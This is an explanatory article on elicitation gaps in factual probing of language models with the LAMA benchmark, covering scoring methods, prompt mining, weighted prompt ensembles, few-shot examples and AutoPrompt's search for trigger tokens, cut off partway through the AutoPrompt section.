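# Elicitation gaps in factual probing: why tuned and oracle prompts score higher than standard cloze prompts on the same language model

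## How cloze probes measure facts, and where the gap appears

A factual probe tests which facts a language model can supply from memory. Many probes use cloze prompts, which are statements with one blank for the model to fill in, such as "Dante was born in ___". The number of correct completions depends a good deal on how the tester words the prompts. BERT-base, a model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, correctly completes about 31% of the facts in a standard benchmark when given the benchmark's own prompts. The figure passes 50% when the tester tries dozens of prompts on each fact and counts the fact as correct if any one of them works. The difference between these two scores for the same unchanged model is an elicitation gap, and researchers disagree about how much of it is knowledge that the benchmark's prompts failed to bring out.

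Researchers still study this question in models newer than BERT. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reviews several lines of work which find that current models hold more facts than they produce. The benchmark is also still used. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) traces a series of multilingual probes back to it, and *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) used it to check whether training on anonymised text keeps facts out of a model. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% after ordinary training and 3.8% after training on anonymised text.

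### What a language model predicts

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its unit is the token, a word or a piece of a word, and it has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given some text, the network computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. In a left-to-right model, which is the design behind the GPT series, the given text is whatever comes before the next token. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product of such predictions:

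p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

BERT is a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, selected 15% of the tokens in each training passage at random, replaced most of them with a special marker, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They trained it on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. BERT-base has 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A cloze prompt is the same kind of fill-in-the-blank task that BERT was trained on.

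BERT can use the words on both sides of the blank in a cloze prompt, but a left-to-right model can use only the words before it. In "Paul Toungui is a ___ by profession", the left-to-right model has to predict the missing word from "Paul Toungui is a", without "by profession" to narrow down the many words that could follow.

### The LAMA probe, step by step

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis). It represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). By the paper's definition, a model knows the fact if it correctly predicts the object in a cloze statement that expresses it. LAMA draws its facts from four sources, including a set of common-sense statements. Most later work on prompts concentrates on the part called T-REx.

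T-REx began as a separate dataset. Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018), in *T-REx*, automatically matched 11 million triples from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, to the opening passages of 3.09 million Wikipedia articles. Some matches are loose. One sample record links Andorra to Catalan by the relation "official language", but the word "Catalan" in the passage only introduces the country's name in that language. Such matches don't affect the ordinary LAMA score, which uses only the triple.

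Petroni and colleagues took 41 relations from this collection, with at most 1,000 facts for each and 34,039 facts in all. Two of the relations are one-to-one, such as "capital of". Another 23 are many-to-one, such as "place of birth", where many people share a city, and 16 are many-to-many, such as "shares border with". Every object is a single token, which excludes answers such as "New York". Filling a blank with several tokens requires extra settings for how to search and score the combinations, and Petroni and colleagues thought these would obscure what they wanted to measure.

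Each relation has one handwritten template, with slots for the subject and the object, which serves as the default prompt for every fact of that relation. Not all of these prompts are natural English. For the relation "applies to jurisdiction", a record in Hugging Face's *LAMA* dataset card has a template that produces "president of the French Republic is a legal term in ___", with "France" as the expected answer.

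The model then ranks the candidate words for the blank. Petroni and colleagues compared models with vocabularies of very different sizes, and the correct word has more competitors in a larger vocabulary, so they restricted the ranking to the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models shared. Where a fact has several correct objects, as with a country's neighbours, they removed all but the one being tested before ranking, so that a model isn't penalised for ranking another correct answer higher. The score for a single fact is precision at k, or P@k, which is 1 if the correct object is among the top k candidates and 0 if not. The main figure reported is usually P@1, which counts only the top-ranked word.

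One of their published examples shows the whole path. The triple is (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence), and the template makes it "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". BERT-large, the 340-million-parameter version, produced this ranking:

| Rank | Word | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | −1.8 |
| 2 | Florence | −1.8 |
| 3 | Naples | −1.9 |
| 4 | Milan | −2.4 |
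| 5 | Bologna | −2.5 |

Rome and Florence both have a log probability of −1.8 after rounding, or about 17%, but Rome ranks first. P@1 for this fact is therefore 0, the same as if the model had predicted an unrelated word, while P@2 is 1. It is plausible that a slightly different sentence would have put Florence first, and equally plausible that the model had only an Italian-sounding name to go on, since all five candidates are Italian cities. The score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

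### Scores, baselines and averages

With the default prompts, BERT-base reaches a P@1 of 31.1% on T-REx and BERT-large reaches 32.3%. The BERT-base figure is an average over relations, each of which counts equally however many facts it has. BERT-base averages 68.0% on the two one-to-one relations, 32.4% on the 23 many-to-one relations and 24.7% on the 16 many-to-many relations. Near misses are common. BERT ranks the correct object among its top ten candidates in around 60% of cases and among its top hundred in 80%.

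The 31.1% score is less impressive when compared with guessing. On T-REx, a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer scores 22.0%. It scores this well because in some relations one answer is much more common than the others. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, point out that more than half of the answers for "native language" are French. Transformer-XL, a left-to-right model that Petroni and colleagues also tested, scored 18.3%, below this baseline, though it had trained on far less text than BERT.

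The 22.0% slightly overstates how well guessing works, because the most common answer was taken from the test facts themselves. When Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, took the most common answer from a separate collection of Wikidata facts, the same strategy scored 17.3%. Subtracting the baseline from BERT's score also doesn't give the amount that BERT knows, because it removes facts that the rule gets right but that BERT may well have stored.

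The method of averaging also matters when one answer is much more common than the others in a relation. Suppose a relation has ten facts, and the right answer is French for eight, Dutch for one and Malayalam for one. Prompt A makes the model answer "French" every time. With prompt B, the model gets five of the French facts right and both of the others.

| | French (8 facts) | Dutch (1 fact) | Malayalam (1 fact) | Micro-average | Macro-average |
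|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 8 correct | 0 correct | 0 correct | 80% | 33% |
| Prompt B | 5 correct | 1 correct | 1 correct | 70% | 88% |

The micro-average is the share of facts answered correctly, and prompt A scores higher on it. The macro-average is the mean of the accuracies for each distinct answer. Prompt B scores higher on this measure, with (62.5 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 87.5% against (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 33.3% for prompt A. Testers then average either score over the 41 relations. The original LAMA figures are micro-averages, and most later papers also report micro-averages.

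Jiang and colleagues added the macro-average for this reason. They found that it lowers the score for always guessing a relation's most common answer from 22.0% to 2.2%, while the score for BERT-base with the default prompts falls much less, from 31.1% to 22.8%. This is fairly good evidence that BERT does more than repeat each relation's most common answer. However, the macro-average gives an answer that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs five hundred times, so a few rare cases can change the score substantially.

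### The lower-bound argument

Petroni and colleagues knew that their templates were not the best possible, because for some relations they had found both better and worse ways to phrase the same query. They therefore interpreted the score as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge, and defended this by analogy with a database, which answers a query only if the user gives the exact name of the relation. If the name is "works-for" and the user types "is-working-for", the database returns nothing even though it contains the information, so a failed query is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

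Jiang and colleagues supported the argument with a reason specific to language models. A fact may appear in the training data in one phrasing, such as "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", and the model may fail to produce it when the prompt is "Barack Obama was born in ___". In one of their examples, BERT ranks Intel first and Microsoft, the correct answer, second when given "DirectX is developed by ___", but ranks Microsoft first when given "DirectX is created by ___". On this view, every improvement in prompts brings the measured score closer to the true amount of knowledge, so testers should look for the prompts that score highest.

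The argument is sound as far as missed facts go. What it leaves out is the opposite error, and some simple accounting makes this visible. Let K be the number of test facts that the model has stored. Let M be the number that it has stored but fails to produce, and let L be the number that it answers correctly without having stored them. The number of correct answers, C, is then

C = K − M + L

The database analogy and the DirectX example both concern M. To conclude that C can never exceed K, we must also assume that L is zero, meaning that a correct answer can only come from the model's stored facts. This is nearly true of a database, which is built to return only what it stores, but a language model always ranks some word first, and that word can be correct even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

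On LAMA, L can be large. The rule that always gives the most common answer has stored nothing about any subject, so its K is zero, but it scores 22.0%. A model can also guess correctly from a subject's name. *E-BERT* (2019) gives the example of the French actor Jean Marais. If BERT treats "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, a correct answer about his language is not sufficient evidence that it has any information about him. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) goes further and describes prompt-based retrieval as mainly "guided guessing", in which the prompt sets the likely answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

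Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might answer correctly merely because it had learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects. This worry seems less damaging than the others. If a model links Dante with Florence because the two names often appear together, the link is still about Dante, and one could reasonably call it a crude stored fact. A general link between Italian-sounding names and Italian cities holds no information about any particular person, so it would produce the same answer for an invented one.

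When testers choose prompts by their success on known facts, reading the score as a lower bound on the model's knowledge requires a further assumption. Zhong and colleagues state this assumption as the condition that facts about some subjects do not help predict the same relation for others. For example, tuning a prompt on Dante's birthplace would not help predict John Donne's. They found that the assumption fails for Wikidata's facts.

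### The elicitation gap and its four forms

An elicitation gap, then, is the difference in score between two ways of questioning the same model about the same facts. Because the model is the same, K is the same, and it drops out when one count is subtracted from the other. If method A is the default prompt and method B is the alternative, the gap in correct answers is

C_B − C_A = (M_A − M_B) + (L_B − L_A)

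The first bracket is the net number of stored facts that method B recovers. The second is the number of extra correct answers that don't come from stored facts. Only the first supports the claim that the model stored more facts than the default score suggested, but a benchmark reports only the sum of the two. The share from each bracket depends heavily on how the tester raised the score, and papers use "tuned" and "oracle" for at least four different procedures.

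Researchers can tune a prompt by selecting it from candidates or by training it. Jiang and colleagues gathered candidate wordings from Wikipedia sentences and by automatic paraphrase, measured their accuracy on a separate set of facts, and used the best one for each relation on the LAMA facts. Zhong and colleagues replaced the prompt's words with lists of numbers and adjusted those numbers on 800 known facts per relation, without changing the model. Both methods need correct answers, but only for facts outside the test, so a user with enough known examples could do the same in practice.

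To compute an oracle score, the tester runs a set of prompts on every fact and marks the fact as correct if any of them succeeds. No user could obtain this score, because knowing which prompt to believe about Conti's birthplace requires knowing where Conti was born. The remaining procedure keeps the prompt's wording and adds a helpful passage. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) added the Wikipedia snippet that LAMA pairs with each fact, which often contains the answer, and called it an oracle context.

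In this literature, "oracle" means using the correct answers to the test facts, either to decide which prompt gets credit or to find the passage. The term also appears outside prompting. The 2019 LAMA paper compares BERT with a conventional fact-extraction system that used an oracle to match names, and that system could be marked correct for finding the right object even when it had attached the object to the wrong subject.

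The term "oracle-tuned" doesn't refer to a single standard method. It could mean an oracle score over a set of tuned prompts, or the score of one prompt per relation chosen by its results on the test facts, and the two can give very different numbers. The rule for giving credit can greatly change the score even when the candidate prompts stay the same. With one set of prompts from Jiang and colleagues, BERT-base scored 31.6% when they used separate facts to choose one prompt per relation, and 52.6% when a correct answer from any prompt in the set counted.

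## Better wording and solved examples

The simplest way to fix a poor prompt is to collect other wordings and keep the one that works best. Jiang and colleagues collected wordings in two ways. One was to search Wikipedia for sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, assuming that such sentences usually state the relation between them. From "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" they kept the words between the two names, which gives the template "x was born in y". This rule fails on "The capital of France is Paris", where the informative word comes before both names. They therefore also used a parser, a program that finds the grammatical links between words, and kept the part of the sentence that connects subject and object, which here gives "capital of x is y". This mining needs no handwritten prompt, but many of the patterns it finds barely express the relation.

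Jiang and colleagues also paraphrased prompts by back-translation. They used a translation system to turn each prompt into seven German versions and each of those into seven English ones, then ranked the 49 results by the probability of the round trip. For example, "x shares a border with y" can become "x has a common border with y" or "x adjoins y". Paraphrases stay closer to the original meaning than mined prompts do, but they vary less.

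To choose among up to 40 candidate prompts per relation, Jiang and colleagues collected about 950 facts per relation from Wikidata, none of them in LAMA. They ran every candidate on these facts and kept the one with the most correct top-ranked answers.

The best single prompts raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4%. Jiang and colleagues tried four pools of candidate prompts, and each improved score comes from the pool that worked best for that model. Paraphrases of the default prompts did best for BERT-base, and mined prompts combined with the defaults did best for BERT-large. The combined pool raised BERT-base by only half a point. BERT-base's gain also disappears in the macro-average, which gives every distinct answer equal weight, because the best single prompts and the defaults both score 22.8%. Its extra correct answers therefore seem to be mostly ones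 that are common in the dataset. BERT-large still improves on the macro-average, from 25.7% to 28.1%.

For some relations, the improvement is large and easy to understand. "x is a type of y" scores 22.7 points higher than the default "x is a subclass of y", and "x recorded for y" scores 17.2 points higher than "x is represented by music label y". Jiang and colleagues observe that mined prompts helped most where the default had complicated syntax or uncommon words. This is plausible for a model trained on ordinary prose, where "subclass" is rare. Other gains are harder to explain by clearer wording. For the religion relation, "x who converted to y" adds 60 points, even though most religious people never converted.

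### Combining several prompts

Choosing one prompt per relation assumes that one wording suits all of its facts. If the training text gave one company's products in announcements and another's in histories, different prompts might work for each. Jiang and colleagues therefore let several prompts vote. In the simplest version, they averaged the log probabilities from the few best prompts. In the stronger version, they learned a weight for each prompt:

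s(y | x, r) = w₁ log P(y | x, t₁) + w₂ log P(y | x, t₂) + … + w_T log P(y | x, t_T)

Here x is the subject, r the relation, y a candidate answer and t₁ to t_T the prompts for that relation. P(y | x, t₁) is the probability the model gives y in the blank of the first prompt. Each relation has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the weights to make the correct answers for the separate set of facts as probable as possible. The candidate with the highest s is the answer.

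Because the formula averages logarithms, a candidate that is very unlikely under one prompt loses heavily even if the other prompts favour it. The log probabilities that Jiang and colleagues published for DirectX can illustrate this, with equal weights for simplicity:

| Candidate | "DirectX is developed by ___" | "DirectX is created by ___" | "___ released the DirectX" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
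| Intel | −1.06 | −2.30 | below −3.19 | below −2.18 |
| Microsoft | −2.21 | −2.23 | −1.77 | −2.07 |

With the first two prompts alone, Intel would still score higher, −1.68 to −2.22. The third prompt reverses the result because Intel isn't among its five most likely words, the fifth of which has a log probability of −3.19. The combined prompts therefore produce the right answer, even though the default prompt gives a wrong answer with high probability.

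Weighted prompts gave the highest scores that Jiang and colleagues obtained without using the test answers:

| | Default prompt | Best single prompt | Weighted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, micro-average | 31.1% | 34.1% | 39.6% |
| BERT-large, micro-average | 32.3% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| BERT-base, macro-average | 22.8% | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| BERT-large, macro-average | 25.7% | 28.1% | 30.7% |

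One prompt tends to get most of the weight, with a few others sharing the rest. For a product's manufacturer, "y introduced the x" received a weight of 0.59, "y announced the x" 0.29 and "x attributed to the y" 0.11. Simple averages of mined prompts worked best with only two or three prompts.

When Jiang and colleagues removed the facts that are easy to guess from the subject's name, weighted prompts still raised accuracy from 21.3% to 29.4% for BERT-base and from 24.2% to 34.5% for BERT-large. Guessing from names therefore can't account for most of the gain. On the full benchmark, the macro-average rises by only 3.8 points for BERT-base and 5.0 for BERT-large, compared with 8.5 and 11.6 for the micro-average. Jiang and colleagues point out that they trained the prompt weights on every example equally, which suits the micro-average. But training this way can also favour prompts that are biased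 towards common answers, whether or not they improve recall.

### One-word edits and transfer between models

Very small changes can matter as much as a new sentence. Among the paraphrases, Jiang and colleagues found pairs of prompts that differ by a single word:

| Relation | Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Position played | "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" | +23.2 |
| Country of origin | "x was created in y" to "x was made in y" | +10.8 |
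| Country of origin | "x was created in y" to "x is created in y" | +10.0 |

Changing "was" to "is" adds no information about the subject, and a person would give the same answer to both versions, so the difference in score comes from how BERT responds to the wording. These are selected examples, and the link between wording and result is looser across all prompts. Jiang and colleagues measured the edit distance between pairs of prompts, which is the amount of change needed to turn one into the other, and found that it had a correlation of 0.25 with how often only one of the two succeeded.

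The best prompts mostly work on other models too, which suggests that they don't just exploit quirks of one network. BERT-base scored 40.1% with weights learned on BERT-large, slightly more than the 39.6% it reached with its own. BERT-large scored 42.2% with BERT-base's weights and 43.9% with its own. ERNIE, a model similar in size to BERT-base that also receives information about named entities, lost more, scoring 43.8% with its own weights and 40.5% with BERT-base's. Even the lower figure is well above the 32.1% it scored with the default prompts.

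This makes quirks of a single network an unlikely explanation. It does not show that the prompts reach more stored facts, because all of these weights came from the same collection of known facts, and a prompt that suits the answers in that collection would also transfer between models.

### Why one wording works and another fails

Jiang and colleagues proposed that a model answers best when the prompt resembles the wording in which it learned the fact. They couldn't test this directly because nobody had controlled which sentences BERT was trained on. Later researchers have tested it by training models on facts under controlled conditions.

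Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained models to memorise statements generated from Wikidata and then queried the same facts in other words. Without further training, the models could answer only when the new wording was very similar to the memorised one. For less similar wordings, they first needed 5 to 100 training statements in the new form. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught the models to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked about the other half. A companion paper, *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), reports that the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and over 96.6% when trained on five versions of each biography, differently worded and with the sentences shuffled.

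In both experiments, a failure could still mean that the model had learned the fact only weakly. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) separated weak learning from failed retrieval by training two copies of Pythia-410M, a small left-to-right model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy trained on 1,000 invented capitals written only as statements, "The capital of A is B", while the other trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question and a line such as "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. Any later difference on the new facts must come from the first stage.

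| Request about a new fact | Statements only | Five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The first copy had learned the capitals but could produce almost none of them when a colon replaced "is" in the request. Even with four times as much training on the new facts, its score for the last request stayed at zero. The second copy's gain from the first stage was also not specific to any fact. When Jang and colleagues gave a model wrong capitals in that stage, or currencies in place of capitals, it still answered 68% and 94% of the two colon requests on average.

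These results support Jiang and colleagues' explanation, with two amendments. First, the words just before the answer matter most. Across sixteen forms, accuracy was 2% when only the last word before the answer matched the training sentence and 97% when the last four did. Second, a model can learn to handle a new wording separately from learning the fact. It is uncertain how far these results apply to BERT, because the facts were invented, the training was artificially uniform, and BERT also reads the words after the blank. The effect is also weaker in some newer models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on statements only, answered 60.3% of the "- Capital of X:" requests.

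Wording still affects scores in recent evaluations. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) separates the facts that a model answers in at least one wording from those it answers in all of them, and suggests that different wordings can trigger different routes to the same stored fact. In multiple-choice tests, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) found that rewording only the correct option raised accuracy on school science questions by about 8% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for models with 3 and 8 billion. The paper concludes that many errors are mismatches of phrasing. The experiment does not establish this, because it replaced the correct option with whichever paraphrase the model scored highest and left the wrong options unchanged. An option tried in several wordings will tend to score higher than one tried in a single wording.

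### Adding solved examples

Another way to improve a prompt is to put a few solved examples before the question, leaving its wording unchanged. This matters more for left-to-right models, which generate text after the prompt. Without examples, such a model has to infer that the tester wants one missing word rather than a continuation of the sentence.

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured the effect with MyriadLAMA, a dataset of 4,100 templates, 100 for each of LAMA's 41 relations. Zhao wrote five templates per relation by hand, and GPT-4 paraphrased each of them 19 times. Human reviewers removed poor paraphrases, and GPT-4 replaced them. With alternative names for the subjects, such as Wikidata aliases, the templates give about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

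New templates were written because the mined ones were poor. Zhao rated samples from several datasets on four yes-or-no criteria for fluency and meaning, without seeing which dataset each template came from. The LPAQA collection, which contains the prompts of Jiang and colleagues, averaged 1.5 out of 4, and only about 40% of its templates could express the intended relation for at least some facts. MyriadLAMA averaged 3.6 and LAMA's own templates 3.7. Zhao was the only rater and had also written part of MyriadLAMA, so the ratings are weak evidence for small differences, but the gap between LPAQA and the other two is large.

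Zhao and colleagues compared four settings. All of them begin with an instruction to predict the missing word of each sentence in one word. The first gives no examples. The second adds four solved sentences about facts from any relation, the third adds four from the same relation in varying templates, and the fourth adds four from the same relation in the same template as the question. In the fourth setting, for instance, "___ consists of pharmacy", with the answer "biology", might precede "___ consists of environmental factors". The following results are for Llama3-8B, which has had no training in following instructions, and Phi3-small, which has:

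| Examples in the prompt | Llama3-8B: correct | Llama3-8B: one-word answers | Phi3-small: correct | Phi3-small: one-word answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 15.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
| Four from any relation | 52.1% | 81.5% | 48.9% | 89.1% |
| Four from the same relation | 68.7% | 90.7% | 63.4% | 92.9% |
| Four in the same template | 72.7% | 91.9% | 66.1% | 94.1% |

Llama3-8B more than doubles its score, while its share of one-word answers rises from 16% to 92%. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the output, so long answers were not penalized for their length and, if anything, had more chances to contain the right word. This makes it harder to conclude that the model already knew the answers and only failed to give them in the required form.

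Phi3-small is a partial control because it gives one-word answers almost 90% of the time even without examples. It has little left to learn about length, yet examples still raise its accuracy by 23.5 points. Without examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B gives one-word answers 79% of the time, five times as often as the original model, but it gets 35.8% of the facts right, only 1.5 points more. Instruction tuning may also have reduced its recall, since it scores lower than the original when both have four examples in the same template. Still, the two comparisons together are fairly good evidence that learning to answer in one word accounts for a small part of the gain from examples.

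Format covers more than length, though. Examples from any relation can show a model what a filled blank looks like, but nothing specific to the relation being tested. They account for 17.8 of the 38.4 points gained by Llama3-8B and 6.3 of the 23.5 gained by Phi3-small. Using examples from the same relation, which show whether the answer should be a city or a country and how specific to make it, adds another 16.7 and 14.5 points. Matching the question's template then adds only 4.0 and 2.7. The largest part of Phi3-small's gain therefore depends on examples that contain the relation's own answers.

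These answers may also help a model to guess. Zhao and colleagues excluded the fact under test from the examples, but they don't report excluding other facts with the same answer. In a relation where half of the facts have the same answer, four random examples include that answer about 94% of the time. A model that has stored nothing about the subject could score well by repeating it. Even so, Llama3-8B gets about the same share of facts right with at least one template whether it sees four examples in the same template (86.3%) or none (87.6%), which suggests that the examples mainly make recall more dependable.

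### The type of answer and the choice within it

An earlier experiment tried to separate two ways solved examples might help BERT, by showing the type of answer expected and by helping it recall the particular fact. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each LAMA prompt for BERT-large, leaving out any example with the same answer as the prompt being tested. P@1 rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. With the examples, 11.8% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 5.9% changed from right to wrong.

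Cao and colleagues then assigned each relation an answer type from Wikidata's hierarchy, in which Chicago is a big city and a big city is a kind of city. They chose the narrowest type that covered more than 80% of the relation's answers. They ranked the correct answer twice, once among all words and once among only words of the right type. If examples helped BERT recall a person's birthplace, the correct city should rise among the cities. With examples, the correct answer's rank within its type rose for 33.1% of the facts, stayed the same for 35.5% and fell for 31.5%. The mean reciprocal rank within the type, which averages scores of 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, went from 0.491 to 0.494.

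The relations that improved most show the same pattern. For employers, examples raised the share of predictions that were businesses by 99 points, but the share that named the right business rose by only 12. The default citizenship prompt, "x is y citizen", calls for "French" where the benchmark expects "France", and it scored 0%. Examples added 43 points, and every corrected answer had changed from the wrong type to the right one.

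Cao and colleagues conclude that examples help BERT produce the right type of answer and contribute little to predicting the fact. The measurements support this, but they don't show whether the gain reflects knowledge. If an example corrects an answer only by making the type clearer, the right word must already have ranked above the others of its type. BERT may have stored the fact but been given a prompt that left the type unclear, in which case the default score was too low. The answer may also be a correct guess, which is much more likely once the type is clear. The continent relation, which improved by 10.9 points, has only a handful of possible answers. BERT-large is also a poor guide to how well newer models can use examples, because it was never trained to continue a pattern of solved cases.

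### Examples without a written prompt

If examples can convey what the tester wants, the wording may be unnecessary. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed it altogether. Their prompt is a list of subjects and answers that share a relation, followed by the subject under test:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

A prompt made only of solved examples could ask for Einstein's year of birth with "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein". The model has to infer the relation from the pairs and then supply the year from memory. One reason to leave out a written prompt is that its wording can give away part of the answer. For example, the mined prompt "x is elected y" rules out every position that nobody is elected to, such as professor. Another reason is that a tester who tries enough wordings will find some that fit the test by accident.

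A couple of example pairs often aren't enough for a model to identify the relation being tested. When the only example paired Einstein with 1879, his birth year, Llama2-7B answered 2007 for the physicist Peter Grünberg, who was born in 1939 and won a Nobel Prize in 2007. With four correct pairs, it answered 1939. Wu and colleagues found that models with higher scores needed fewer examples, and chose to use 50 for every model.

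False examples do more harm when the prompt doesn't state the relation in words. When the prompt contained the words "was born in", Llama2-7B still gave Grünberg's year correctly after examples with false years. Without those words, it answered 2007 again after four pairs that mostly had false years. Wu and colleagues tested this further by giving Mistral-7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their years of birth. Once the model had seen enough of the list, it gave the correct years an average probability of about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the laureates with invented people hardly affected the probabilities for those around them, but giving 40 real laureates false years reduced the probabilities sharply. This fits the idea that the model uses the pairs to work out the question, because a false year for a known person is evidence that the list is about something else.

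Wu and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. In the open-ended test, the correct answer had to appear in the text that the model generated. In the multiple-choice test, the model compared the correct answer with 99 others from the same relation, so an answer of the wrong type could not win and a random guess had a 1% chance. The results below are averages for four models on 12 relations:

| Prompt | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
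|---|---|---|
| Mined prompts | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Handwritten prompts | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| 50 pairs, no written prompt | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The multiple-choice column nearly repeats, on newer models, Cao and colleagues' comparison of ranks within a type. Controlling the form and type of the answer reduces the advantage over handwritten prompts from 16 points to 7, so more than half of it comes from giving the right sort of answer. The other 7 points are a departure from BERT, for which examples made almost no difference within a type. The advantage is much larger for some relations. For the position a player has on a team, where BERT was so sensitive to "in" and "at", accuracy rises from 0.17 with handwritten prompts to 0.43.

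The 7 points can't all be credited to recovered facts, because fifty pairs also show the model which answers are common in a relation. The comparison also used three handwritten and three mined prompts chosen at random for each relation, so the many-shot method was not compared with the best available wording. On one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, Wu and colleagues put written prompts between the subjects and answers of the same examples. The bare pairs did as well or better for some models, which suggests that wording adds little once there are enough examples.

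Because the same list works for any model, they could test 49 open models on 20,000 facts covering 50 relations. Llama-2 scored 0.74 with 7 billion parameters and 0.85 with 70 billion, but the larger model missed about 20% of the facts the smaller one got right. Models further trained for chat usually scored lower than the originals. Zhao and colleagues likewise found lower scores after instruction tuning in most of their comparisons.

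Wu and colleagues are careful about what a correct answer means. A model that completes "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Germany and Berlin in the same way as the other pairs, but it hasn't shown that it connects this link with the word "capital". A prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" tests that connection but not the similarity to France and Paris. A correct answer to either prompt doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact elsewhere, for example to say where the German parliament meets.

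Some theoretical work supports the method's assumption that the pairs identify the relation and a separate memory supplies the fact. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified model built this way and shows that it can learn to combine the two from very few training samples relative to the number of stored facts. But a model does have to learn to combine them. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer models on artificial text about 256 subjects. The models recalled the facts well in sentences like those they had trained on, but almost never from bare pairs. After further training on bare pairs for half of the subjects, they could also answer for the other half, whose facts they must have stored earlier. Large models usually manage bare pairs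 without such training, but a model that scores low on this test may still be able to give some of the missing facts in a sentence.

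## Training a prompt on known facts

A tester can also use known facts to build the prompt, instead of including them in it as examples. An algorithm adjusts the prompt in small steps until the model gets as many of the known facts right as possible, and the tester then uses that prompt on the test facts. This method raised BERT-base's score on LAMA from 31.1% to 48.6%, a larger gain than better wording or weighted prompts had given. But the known facts shape the prompt far more than when they are only used to choose among 40 sentences, so the prompt may pick up information about the answers that BERT never stored.

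### AutoPrompt's search over words

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, searched for prompts made of real tokens. Each prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger" tokens and the blank:

x t₁ t₂ t₃ t₄ t₅ ___

Every fact of a relation gets the same trigger tokens. They begin as placeholders, and the algorithm replaces them one at a time.

BERT-base has about 30,000 tokens to choose from, and running the model with each of them at every step would take too long. The algorithm therefore makes a shortlist. BERT-base represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, its embedding. For one position in the prompt, the algorithm computes the gradient g, which gives, for each of the 768 numbers, how much a small increase would raise the log probability of the correct answers. Replacing the current token t with a new token w then changes that log probability by approximately

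(e(w) − e(t)) · g

where e(w) and e(t) are the two embeddings. The term e(t) · g is the same for every candidate, so the algorithm can rank the whole vocabulary by e(w) · g without running the model again. The estimate is rough, because swapping one word for another is not a small change. The algorithm therefore runs the model with each token on the shortlist, using a separate batch of facts, and keeps the best one.

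Shin and colleagues collected up to 1,000 training facts per relation from T-REx, adding facts from Wikidata for relations that had fewer. None of these facts is in the LAMA test set. They used 80% of the facts for the search and the other 20% as a development set for choosing the final prompt. They also excluded proper nouns and all answers in the training facts from the trigger tokens, so that the search couldn't put a common answer into the prompt.

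They reported a P@1 of 42.9% with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven. Zhong and colleagues got 42.2% when they scored the published five-token prompts with LAMA's own vocabulary. Some of the largest gains came from prompts that no person would write:

| Relation | Default prompt | P@1 | AutoPrompt | P@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | "x plays ___ music" | 0.8% | "x freaking genre orchestra fiction acid ___" | 55.3% |
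| Position played | "x plays in ___ position" | 0.5% | "x played colors skier ↔ defensive ___" | 41.7% |
| Citizenship | "x is ___ citizen" | 0.0% | "x m³ badminton pieces internationally representing ___" | 45.8% |
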